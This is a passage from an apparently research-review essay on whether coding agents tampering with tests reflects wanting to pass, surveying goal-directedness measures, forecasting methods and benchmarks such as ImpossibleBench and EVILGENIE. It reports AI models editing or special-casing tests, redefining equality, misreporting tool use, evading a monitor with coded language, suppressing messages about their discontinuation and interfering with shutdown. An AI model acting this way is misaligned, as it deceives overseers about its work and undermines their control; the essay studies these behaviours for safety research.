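A network can be described as wanting things even though it is a mechanism that turns text into text. Orseau and colleagues discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move without searching ahead. It is entirely reactive, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short. The choice of rival model is a more serious worry. The device models in the grid had no information about where the balloons were, and a device model with the map might have predicted the straight path just as well. Similarly, an account of what a coding agent wants may predict its behavior better than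 a crude account of its habits but worse than a good one.

### Goal-directedness as an improvement on chance

The rival in MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, is chance. Following Dennett, they ask how much better a proposed goal predicts than picking options at random. A utility function $U$ represents the goal. The predicted probability of action $d$ in situation $s$ is

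$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}.$$

The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the system picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes certain. Among all behaviors that achieve a given level of success, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision with $n$ options, the goal-directedness of an actual behavior $\pi$ is

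$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and $U$ is $+1$ for getting the cheese and $-1$ for missing it. The best fit is $\beta = \ln 2$, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then $-0.50$, against $-0.69$ for a coin toss, so its goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would get the same score, because the measure captures how far the result is from chance in either direction.

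A system scores zero for a goal that its actions can't affect, and it scores low for an easy goal. In a grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to four, and the score of the best possible behavior fell because more behaviors would have reached the target anyway. Similarly, if nearly any change to the pricing function would make the tests pass, passing them should be little evidence that the agent was aiming to.

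The score depends heavily on how the analyst divides up the options and outcomes, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. In an invented example, an agent stuck on a bug edits the test in 60% of runs, and only that edit produces a pass. If the analyst counts two options, editing the test and doing anything else, the score is 0.02, because 60% is close to the 50% expected by chance. If the analyst counts 100 possible edits, the score is 2.09. MacDermott and colleagues also warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text, because some utility function fits any fixed text perfectly, which is the trivial-fit objection. They instead measure goals over the results of actions.

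Their measure has other limits that matter for coding agents. It requires running alternative behaviors in the same environment, so an analyst can't compute it from old logs alone. It also chooses the $\beta$ that best fits the behavior it then scores. This does little harm when $\beta$ is the only adjustable number and there is plenty of data, but if the analyst also searches through many utility functions for the best one, a high score may result from the search. Even without that problem, a high score applies only to situations like those observed, where a false goal can predict well because it correlates with the true one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate the two goals, but leave this to later work.

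*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on a language model that navigates a grid. One set rearranges the grid without changing the task's difficulty and checks whether the model performs as well as before. A model that pursues the target should, but one that relies on a familiar layout may not.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

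Another test is to give the agent what it supposedly wants and see whether it stops trying to get it. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), an agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if something else were going to destroy the car, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

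In simplified notation, let $\pi$ be what the agent does, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $Y$ the outcomes in question. The agent intended $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y = Y_\pi}].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if $Y$ turned out as it does under $\pi$. $Y$ must also contain nothing superfluous, which excludes side effects like Alice's car. It can contain several outcomes, because people often act for several reasons. Someone who gives to charity to help others, to look good and to save tax might not give for any one of these reasons alone.

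The inequality needs the agent's own beliefs and utilities, which nobody can read off a coding agent. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that refers only to behavior. If $\Gamma(M)$ is what the agent does in environment $M$, it intended $Y$ when

$$\Gamma(M) \ne \Gamma(M_{Y = Y_\pi}),$$

that is, when it acts differently once $Y$ is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always acts optimally, whatever changes in its environment, and that changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. For other systems the behavioral version is generous. A thermostat stops heating when someone else keeps the room warm, so by this test it intends a warm room.

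Programs trained to play the video game CoinRun illustrate the test. The coin normally sits at the far right of the level. A program trained only on such levels still ran to the right-hand end when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Since guaranteeing the coin did not change the program's behavior, it had not been running right in order to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. The first program's behavior on ordinary levels would have supported the claim that it wanted the coin.

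For the shop agent, the action is changing 90 to 100, and the alternative is leaving the test alone and reporting that the bug remains. The continued overcharging of customers is like Alice's car, since nobody supposes that the agent edits the test to overcharge them. To find out whether the agent intended a pass, the developer could set the build server to record a pass on the $100 test whatever the code does, and tell the agent so. The agent should still see the failing run, because if the developer switched the test off, a habit triggered by failing tests would also stop and would look like an intention.

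One guarantee can't separate a want for the pass itself from a want for acceptance, because the pass leads to acceptance. Two guarantees can:

| What the developer guarantees | Wants the pass itself | Wants acceptance | Habit set off by a failing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server records a pass | Stops editing the test | Stops editing the test | Carries on |
| The developer accepts the work even if the test fails | Carries on | Stops editing the test | Carries on |

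An agent that thought the 90 was a typing error would carry on in both rows, as would an agent acting from habit. The first agent intends the test file to be correct, and the developer would have to guarantee that as well, for example by saying that a colleague will check every expected value tomorrow.

The same reasoning applies to a case that Smith and colleagues found hard to classify. Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarding it for favoring certain nationalities while a monitor penalized any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may only have learned a reflex of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they want further investigation. If the model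 were convinced that every summary would get past the monitor, it would no longer need coded language if it had been planning, but it would keep writing the same summaries if it had only learned a reflex.

Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4. When told to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept trying when the user said "apple" instead. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But Ward and colleagues think the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize what the text was about, or may have led it to put being harmless above being helpful.

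A guarantee given in words can always suggest other things to the agent. The shop agent might conclude from the notice about the build server that the test is broken, or that somebody is checking its behavior, which any statement about grading in a prompt could suggest. These GPT-4 demonstrations also compare single replies. A coding agent that edits tests in 60% of runs will sometimes leave them alone by chance, so a developer needs to compare many runs with the guarantee to many without it.

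### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested belief attributions on nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They reasoned that if a model has a degree of belief about an uncertain fact, that one number should account for its answers to many different questions. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the uncertain fact was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In transcripts of the game Werewolf, it was whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it was which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average result.

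Each model had to give 16 outputs per case: a numerical probability, two judgments on five-point scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, a model might have to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, decide whether to take a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise, and decide whether to screen when a missed case counted four times as much as a false alarm. All three decisions have the same 20% cutoff for anyone who simply maximizes the expected payoff.

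For each case there is one latent belief $z$ between 0 and 1. The probability of a "yes" on any given decision is

$$\text{logit} \Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(z) = \ln \frac{z}{1-z}.$$

Each decision has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $z$ is the same for all of them. The formula is testable because $\beta$ must be positive, which means that "yes" becomes more likely as the belief grows stronger. With no restrictions on the curve, a single number could encode any pattern of answers.

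Smolin and Wilder estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second latent number or allowing more flexible curves made no detectable difference. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers.

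They also made predictions for kinds of question, and for whole domains, that they had left out when fitting. For this they gave all the matched decisions the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and added the cutoff $\tau$ implied by the instructions:

$$\text{logit} \Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau)].$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 3$, a model with a screening threshold of 20% would say "yes" 83% of the time if its belief was 0.3, and 8% of the time if it was 0.1. The formula has no terms specific to kidneys or bets, so researchers can fit it on Werewolf and the survey experiments and then apply it to patients. For the most capable models, such predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation, even when both the domain and the kind of question were new.

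Weaker models lost much more accuracy in new settings. They often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required for an equivalent decision framed differently. Smolin and Wilder still think it useful to say that these models have degrees of belief, though not exact probabilities. That is partly fair, since the models' answers did vary with $z$, but an observer then has to learn a separate cutoff for each framing of the question. This weakens the attribution, which should spare the observer that work.

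As the last section described, instances of one model can reach different beliefs by reasoning differently about the same case, which also limits prediction. Answers generally predicted a decision better when they followed the same stretch of reasoning as the decision than when they followed a different one, sometimes substantially better. This suggests that a belief measured in a fresh session may be a poor guide to a run in which the coding agent has already concluded that the 90 is a typo.

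None of the three domains is coding. The models answered one question at a time, without tools, and Smolin and Wilder say the next step is to study tasks beyond such one-off decisions. They also tested beliefs but not desires, because their prompts supplied the goal as a cutoff, a bet or a cost, which the capable models combined with a consistent belief. People disagree about the shop agent's goal. We also can't tell from the comparisons with more flexible versions of the same formula how well a different kind of rival would have done, such as a program that predicts decisions from the wording of each case.

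Still, a coding study could apply the formula, with $z$ as the agent's degree of belief that the tests decide acceptance and $a = 1$ as an edit to the test. $\beta$ is zero if the edits are a trained habit, because they then don't depend on the belief, and positive if the agent edits the test to gain acceptance. Estimating $\beta$ from ordinary runs would be risky, though, since a confusing task might both strengthen the agent's belief and make it more likely to tamper. Researchers would have to change the belief while keeping the task the same.

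### Scoring predictions for a new condition

The numbers in this example are invented. Agents hack in 60% of runs when passing tests decides acceptance. A developer then sets up a new condition in which acceptance ignores the tests, and tells the agents so. The frequency account has no records of this condition, so it predicts 60% again. The habit account also predicts 60%, since a habit persists when the reason for it is gone. The want account predicts 10%, which allows for a few agents that overlook the notice or don't believe it. If a share $f$ of the runs turn out to be hacks, an account that predicted $p$ has an average log loss of

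$$L = -\left[f \ln p + (1-f)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

| Hacks in 100 runs | Frequency or habit account (60%) | Want account (10%) | Frequency account already fitted to the new condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 55 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.69 |

With 15 hacks, the want account clearly predicts better than the other account. With 55, it does much worse because its prediction was confident and wrong, although the other account's 60% prediction does no better than a coin toss. The two accounts tie at about 31 hacks, so the developer knows before running anything that fewer hacks would count for the want and more would count against it.

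A large difference in score between two predictions can be misleading. With 15 hacks, the difference over 100 independent runs is about 42, which by the Bayesian calculation in *Agents and Devices* means odds of more than a billion billion to one. That is overwhelming evidence against "60% as before" but not for a want, because an agent that had misunderstood its job and was corrected by the notice would also hack less. A prediction of 15% on those grounds would have scored slightly better than the want account.

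The last column assumes that the developer has already collected enough runs in the new condition to know the true rate. In that case, attributing a want to the agent doesn't improve the prediction, and with 15 hacks the simple record does slightly better (0.42 against 0.43). The intentional stance is therefore useful when data are missing. A fair comparison uses conditions that nobody used to build either account, with both predictions written down in advance. The 10% prediction means little if its author chose it after seeing the results, and the frequency account should include any relevant records that exist, such as earlier runs in which a notice changed what counted.

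*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares four methods of predicting how much sure money people would regard as equal in value to a gamble. Two are economic theories, which derive choices from how people value money and weigh risks, much as the intentional stance does. The other two are flexible machine-learning methods that look for any pattern in the data. The paper measures each method's transfer error, which is its average loss when fitted on some groups of people and tested on another group.

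When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested on the same group, the machine-learning methods did slightly better than the economic theories for most groups. On new groups, the economic theories were more reliable. The researchers divided each method's error on a new group by roughly the lowest error any of the methods could achieve on that group. This ratio mostly lay between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, a standard account of how people treat risk, and between 1.02 and 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The random forest often transferred well, but its failures were much worse than those of prospect theory.

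When Andrews and colleagues kept only groups that had faced the same gambles, all the methods transferred about equally well, so differences between the people were not the main difficulty. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) stresses that the economic model has the advantage when the new gambles differ from the old ones and prediction requires extrapolation. It cites a similar result for conditional cash payments to families, where models built on economic theory led to better policy advice in new contexts than black-box methods did.

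This is encouraging for wants as predictors, but prospect theory is a precise formula that economists have fitted to many people's choices. "It wants the tests to pass" has no such formula yet, and the 10% in the example was a guess. A developer with thousands of logs from ordinary tasks and only a guess about what the agent wants may do better to start with the logs.

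## Predicting from frequencies and task features

A developer who starts with the logs needs no opinion about what the agent wants. If $k$ of the same model's $n$ earlier runs on similar tasks included a change to the tests, a common estimate of the rate for the next ones is

$$\hat p = \frac{k + \tfrac12}{n + 1}.$$

The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the behavior hasn't appeared yet. For 498 runs, the forecast is 0.1% with no cases and 1.7% with eight.

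The argument for ignoring motives is that the count of past tampering already includes their effects. Some of that tampering may have come from habit, some from a misreading and some from wanting the tests to pass, but if the next tasks resemble the old ones, the same mix of causes should produce about the same rate. An account of the agent's wants can then help only by predicting which runs will involve tampering, and ordinary task features, such as tests that contradict the instructions, may predict that just as well.

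### What to count

A forecast based on past frequencies depends on how the runs were labeled. In *FrogNano*, automatic detectors flag suspicious runs, and a further step decides which flags count as reward hacking. A submission that changes only test files counts, although it usually earns no reward. Writing a new test that can't fail and presenting it as proof that the code works is classed only as a reporting fault. Counting every flag would give a higher rate of reward hacking from the same logs.

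*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids such judgments by planting loopholes in command-line tasks, so that software can record whether an agent used one. But the count leaves out any hack the designers didn't plant.

### Forecasting a new model's rates

OpenAI has tried this kind of forecasting on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model labeled the replies, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, they graded real conversations in the same way. Across 60 misbehavior-release pairs, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

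Some of that correlation must come from the fact that certain misbehaviors are always much more common than others. A stricter baseline assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in eight of the 11 such categories. The last model's rates are therefore a good forecast unless the rates change substantially.

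The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that a perfect copy of the real environment would have kept every error within a factor of about 2.5.

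Those conversations did not include coding-agent sessions, which are harder to simulate because every step depends on the state of the files. In a separate trial on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, a language model imitated the tools' outputs. When it had the original code and records of earlier tool calls, a second model could not tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

Benchmarks are a riskier source of rates. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts, it classified as tests at least 98.9% of those from standard evaluations, including impossible coding tasks, and 5.4% of ordinary conversations. If an agent acts differently when a task looks like a test, its benchmark rate may be wrong for the online shop.

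### From a thousand tasks to a million

A developer who has seen no tampering in 1,000 tasks may still want to know what to expect in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small sample by measuring how likely each query is to produce the behavior, for instance by repeating it many times. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Even tiny probabilities matter at scale, because the chance of at least one case in $n$ queries is

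$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

With 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this is 63%.

Often, though, a few queries carry most of the risk. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

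and they fit the curve to the ten riskiest queries in the sample.

In a hypothetical coding example, the riskiest task in 100 leads to tampering in 0.1% of runs, and the riskiest in 1,000 leads to it in 1%. If $Q$ is the riskiest task's tampering rate, $-\ln Q$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, the riskiest task in 10,000 should lead to tampering in 4.6% of runs, and the riskiest in 100,000 in 13%. A developer could therefore predict that some task will often lead to tampering before seeing one that does.

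Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A simpler curve fitted to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. The method was more accurate on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average.

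These trials covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the sample. The queries came from the same source, so the trials did not test what happens when users start asking for different things. Repeating a coding task hundreds of times also costs much more than repeating a question, so a developer might be able to afford the method for only a small set of tasks.

### Adding the features of the task

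A statistical forecast can also use what is known about each task. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 invented settings, mostly office work such as sorting messages or security alerts. Each setting gave the model a chance to do something its users would not approve of, such as suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied twelve features independently and fitted

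$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}),$$

where $P$ is the probability of the unsanctioned act, $b$ sets the starting rate for a given model and setting, and each $c_i$ is the effect of one feature. An effect of 0.69 doubles the odds, which takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

Six of the features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing an aim. They included a conflict between the AI's goals and the humans', and whether the act would work. The other six, which were non-strategic, included instructions to act independently, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text. Strategic and non-strategic features predicted behavior about equally well. Whether the act would work made little difference, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models' misbehavior was not strongly driven by consequences. They add that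 the models may have missed the cues, which were often subtle.

The equation has no variable for what the agent wants, but the researchers used ideas about goal-seeking agents to choose half of its features and predict the direction of their effects. Of the large effects for stated goals and goal conflicts, 92% went in the predicted direction. A statistical account can therefore capture much of what the intentional stance gets right, if someone has already collected runs in which the relevant features vary.

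### Tampering that doesn't pay

Counts can also show whether a shortcut tends to accompany success. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team reviewed how its model Qwen-Turbo behaved on bug-fixing tasks used for training. The team had already hardened the environment by removing later changes from the projects' histories and cutting off network access where a task didn't need it.

| Behavior | Share of runs showing it | Share of those runs that passed | Correlation with passing (φ) |
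|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | | 59.99% | |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | −0.051 |
| Altering the test setup | 8.25% | 41.47% | −0.113 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −0.112 |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% | −0.036 |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | +0.054 |

The coefficient φ is an ordinary correlation between whether a run showed the behavior and whether it passed. It depends on both the difference in pass rates and how common the behavior is. This is why fitting code to visible tests correlates more strongly with the outcome than changing the tests does, even though its pass rate is closer to the average.

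The Qwen Team concludes that hardening reduced the advantage of several known shortcuts, but the table covers only the hardened environment. Agents also probably tamper more on hard tasks, so the table doesn't show that tampering lowers the chance of passing. If an agent changes tests only where it would otherwise pass 30% of the time, and doing so raises this to 47%, tampering helps even though the pass rate is still below average. Comparing runs of the same task with and without tampering would remove this problem. The categories are also broad. One of the paper's examples of test tampering is an agent that added a file to the test folder to reproduce a bug.

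Even if changing the tests gains the agent nothing, the 3.69% rate doesn't show whether it changes them out of habit or in order to pass, because the agent may not know that the edit is useless, as with the edits in CAISI's logs.

A decline during training wouldn't show that the behavior had a purpose either, because reinforcement learning makes unrewarded behavior rarer whatever produced it. The Qwen Team later penalized shortcuts that an automatic monitor recognized. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, the model trained without the penalty set off the monitor in 51.5% of runs, and the model trained with it did so in 2.1%. Neither figure includes hacks that the monitor can't recognize. It would be better evidence of purpose if an agent stopped, without further training, once it learned that the edit wouldn't work. Frequency forecasts can also become outdated quickly,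 because the first model's record would have predicted shortcuts in about half of the retrained model's runs.

### Runs that fail in different ways

A stable want should push repeated runs toward the same result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how far models' errors do repeat. They run each task many times and split the error into bias, which comes from the average result being wrong, and variance, which is the scatter around that average. Their measure of "error-incoherence" is

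$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

For coding, they ran each model 30 times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and recorded which unit tests the finished code passed. If a test passes in a share $q$ of the runs, its error is $1-q$, its squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$, so its incoherence (variance divided by error) is $q$. A test that fails in 27 of 30 runs has an incoherence of 0.1, because the failure nearly always recurs, while one that fails in 3 of 30 has an incoherence of 0.9.

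Hägele and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Differences in difficulty between tasks don't fully explain this, because coding runs with more than the median number of actions for their task were also more incoherent than the shorter runs, at similar scores. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The researchers expect that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, it will mostly not be because they are pursuing a stable goal.

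An agent's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict its behavior from what it seems to want. If the shop agent tampers in 60% of identical runs and nothing visible beforehand distinguishes them, the best possible forecast is a 60% chance of tampering. Someone who is nearly certain that the agent will tamper because it "wants the tests to pass" will score worse than someone who only counted how often it tampered in earlier runs.

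But a noisy agent can still have a goal. A mouse that goes for the cheese 80% of the time is still pursuing cheese. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who proposed the "hot mess" theory, used humans as his example of incoherent agents, and humans have goals. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that, by the paper's measure, a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million counts as highly incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers conceded in the comments that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

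The coding result is also limited as evidence about reward hacking because it measures error by failed tests, so an agent that passed every test by cheating would have no measured error. Hägele and colleagues believe that faulty rewards played no meaningful part in their tasks, but they worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will increasingly dominate as models improve.

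Comparing the results of the shop agent's repeated runs would be more informative than comparing its methods, since an agent that wants passing tests could use different methods to get them. If the agent leaves the test failing and says so in a third of the runs, either the want is weaker than other influences or the agent forms it in only some runs.

### Familiar tasks and new conditions

When the model, the tools and the kind of task stay the same, it is hard to predict behavior better than past frequencies do. With 1,000 comparable runs and a tampering rate of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and nobody can yet derive a rate that precisely from what an agent wants. A developer can also use a regression to forecast new combinations of familiar features. If she has seen vague instructions and locked test files only separately, she can estimate the tampering rate when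 they occur together, assuming that their effects are additive on the regression's scale.

Someone who predicts from frequencies and task features can't estimate the effect of a feature that never varied in her data. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that predictions would be accurate after a sudden change in what models can do. Järviniemi and colleagues give an example in which accurate counts aren't enough to determine why a behavior became less frequent. A newly trained model interferes with its own shutdown less often than earlier models did. It may care less about staying on, or it may have become more reluctant to interfere with procedures that people have set up. Either would explain the lower rate, but they lead to different predictions about how the model would respond to a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown.

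The same could happen with the shop agent. Suppose retraining makes it edit tests half as often, and the developer then gives it a new tool that can change the build server's settings. If the agent now cares less about getting a pass, it should mostly leave the settings alone. If it has only learned not to touch test files, it may use the new tool to get a pass instead. The old logs contain no runs with the tool, so she can't use them to predict which it will do.

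## Experiments that change the task or the instructions

A developer whose logs contain no runs with a new tool can produce some. She keeps the model and the harness fixed, changes one feature of the situation, and compares how often the agent hacks with and without the change. Because she decides which runs get the change, she can rule out that the feature simply turned up more often on confusing tasks, as it might have in ordinary logs. Chance can still mislead her. If the agent hacks in shares $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ of $n_1$ and $n_0$ independent runs, the difference between the shares has a standard error of about

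$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n_0}}.$$

With rates near 50%, this is 20 percentage points for 12 runs per condition and just under 4 for 349.

An agent that hacks because it wants to pass the tests should hack more when no honest solution passes, and one that hacks because it misread the request should stop once somebody clarifies it. If the hacking is a trained habit, either change should affect it much less.

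### Taking away the honest solution

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues took 349 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects and 103 programming puzzles, and had Claude Sonnet 4 corrupt the tests in two ways. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, for example from the correct 4 to 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original line and adds a copy with a different value, so that the same input has to give both 4 and 5. For the real projects, the researchers discarded any corrupted test that the official fix or the unfixed code passed.

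An agent can then pass only by violating the specification, the written description of what the code should do. Its pass rate is therefore its hacking rate, though this misses hacks that fail. Nobody has to judge the logs, which is an advantage because language models that read transcripts of successful hacks on the real projects caught only 42–65% of them.

The agents could read and edit the tests but were told not to modify them. They could submit up to 10 times, with feedback on what had failed. Zhong and colleagues report that, on the one-off version of the real projects, GPT-5 hacked 76% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%.

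These tasks are all impossible, so the rates don't show how much the impossibility contributes. *EVILGENIE* gives a rough comparison because it includes both clear problems and problems whose tests reject valid answers. Gabor and colleagues put each of 154 hard programming problems in a folder with a test script and most of the tests, and gave the agents ten minutes and full access. To detect hacks, they recorded changes to the test files, had language models judge the final code, and held back up to ten tests per problem, since hard-coded answers should fail on unseen cases. They then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. The held-back tests were a poor detector on their own. Of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests and failed a held-back one, only seven were hacks. Four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case, and three used rules of thumb that solved only part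 of the problem.

All three agents hard-coded answers more often when the tests were faulty. Codex's rate rose the most. Claude Code (running Sonnet 4) went from hard-coding on 2.1% of the clear problems to three of the nine faulty ones, and Gemini CLI went from none of the clear problems to two of the faulty ones. This is what we would expect if the agents wanted to pass the tests. But a faulty test also gives the agent information about what the developer expects. In one problem, any pair of numbers (A, 1) is a correct answer for a certain input, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent that hard-codes this pair passes the test and also gives a correct answer to the problem.

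Gabor and colleagues suspect that this matters to the agents. *ImpossibleBench* drew its puzzles from the same collection, but the hard-coded answers to its puzzles would have been wrong. GPT-5 with tools hacked about 0% of those puzzles and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%, compared with 44% and 33% of the faulty problems in *EVILGENIE*. An agent that cared only about passing the tests would have no reason to treat the two cases differently. But the comparison is weak, because *EVILGENIE* had only nine faulty problems and *ImpossibleBench* gave much stricter instructions.

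In *ImpossibleBench*, agents hacked the impossible version of a task more often when the original was easier. This is surprising if one expects agents to cheat when the work is too hard for them, but Zhong and colleagues point out that even a shortcut can require a good understanding of the code.

### Locking the test file

Zhong and colleagues also made the tests read-only and undid any changes before scoring, which shows whether agents find another way to pass. This restriction worked particularly well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly hacked by editing tests. The model could still have used special-casing, which means writing code that recognizes a test's input and returns the expected output, but it evidently did not do so enough to make up for the lost edits.

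OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. On the conflicting version of the real projects, GPT-5 and o3 each used four methods, and each method accounted for more than 14% of their hacks. They edited tests, special-cased inputs, made functions return different results on successive calls, and redefined when two values count as equal. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their hacks. The explanation "it wants the tests to pass" therefore seems to fit the OpenAI models better than Opus 4.1, whose hacking looks more like a habit of using one method.

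A lock is also evidence that the developer doesn't want the tests changed, so an agent that had misunderstood this might stop when it finds the lock. And a model that uses four methods across many tasks may not have switched methods within any single task. A more informative experiment would lock the file just after the agent first tried to edit it.

### Saying whether the tests or the specification should give way

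"Fix the bug and get the tests to pass" doesn't tell an agent what to do when the tests are wrong. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, measured how much less agents cheat when the instructions cover this case. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The prompt told the agent to follow the specification and not edit the test file, and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. A run counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file, or if its code passed the contradictory test after the researchers restored the original file.

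Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 runs each. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The researchers later added Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3, one of which cheated in 69% of its runs and the other in all of them.

Ozer and Nti then added one sentence telling the agent that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs. The two Claude models, which hadn't cheated before, account for 80 of these runs. The other five models would have cheated in about 155 of the remaining 200 at their earlier rates.

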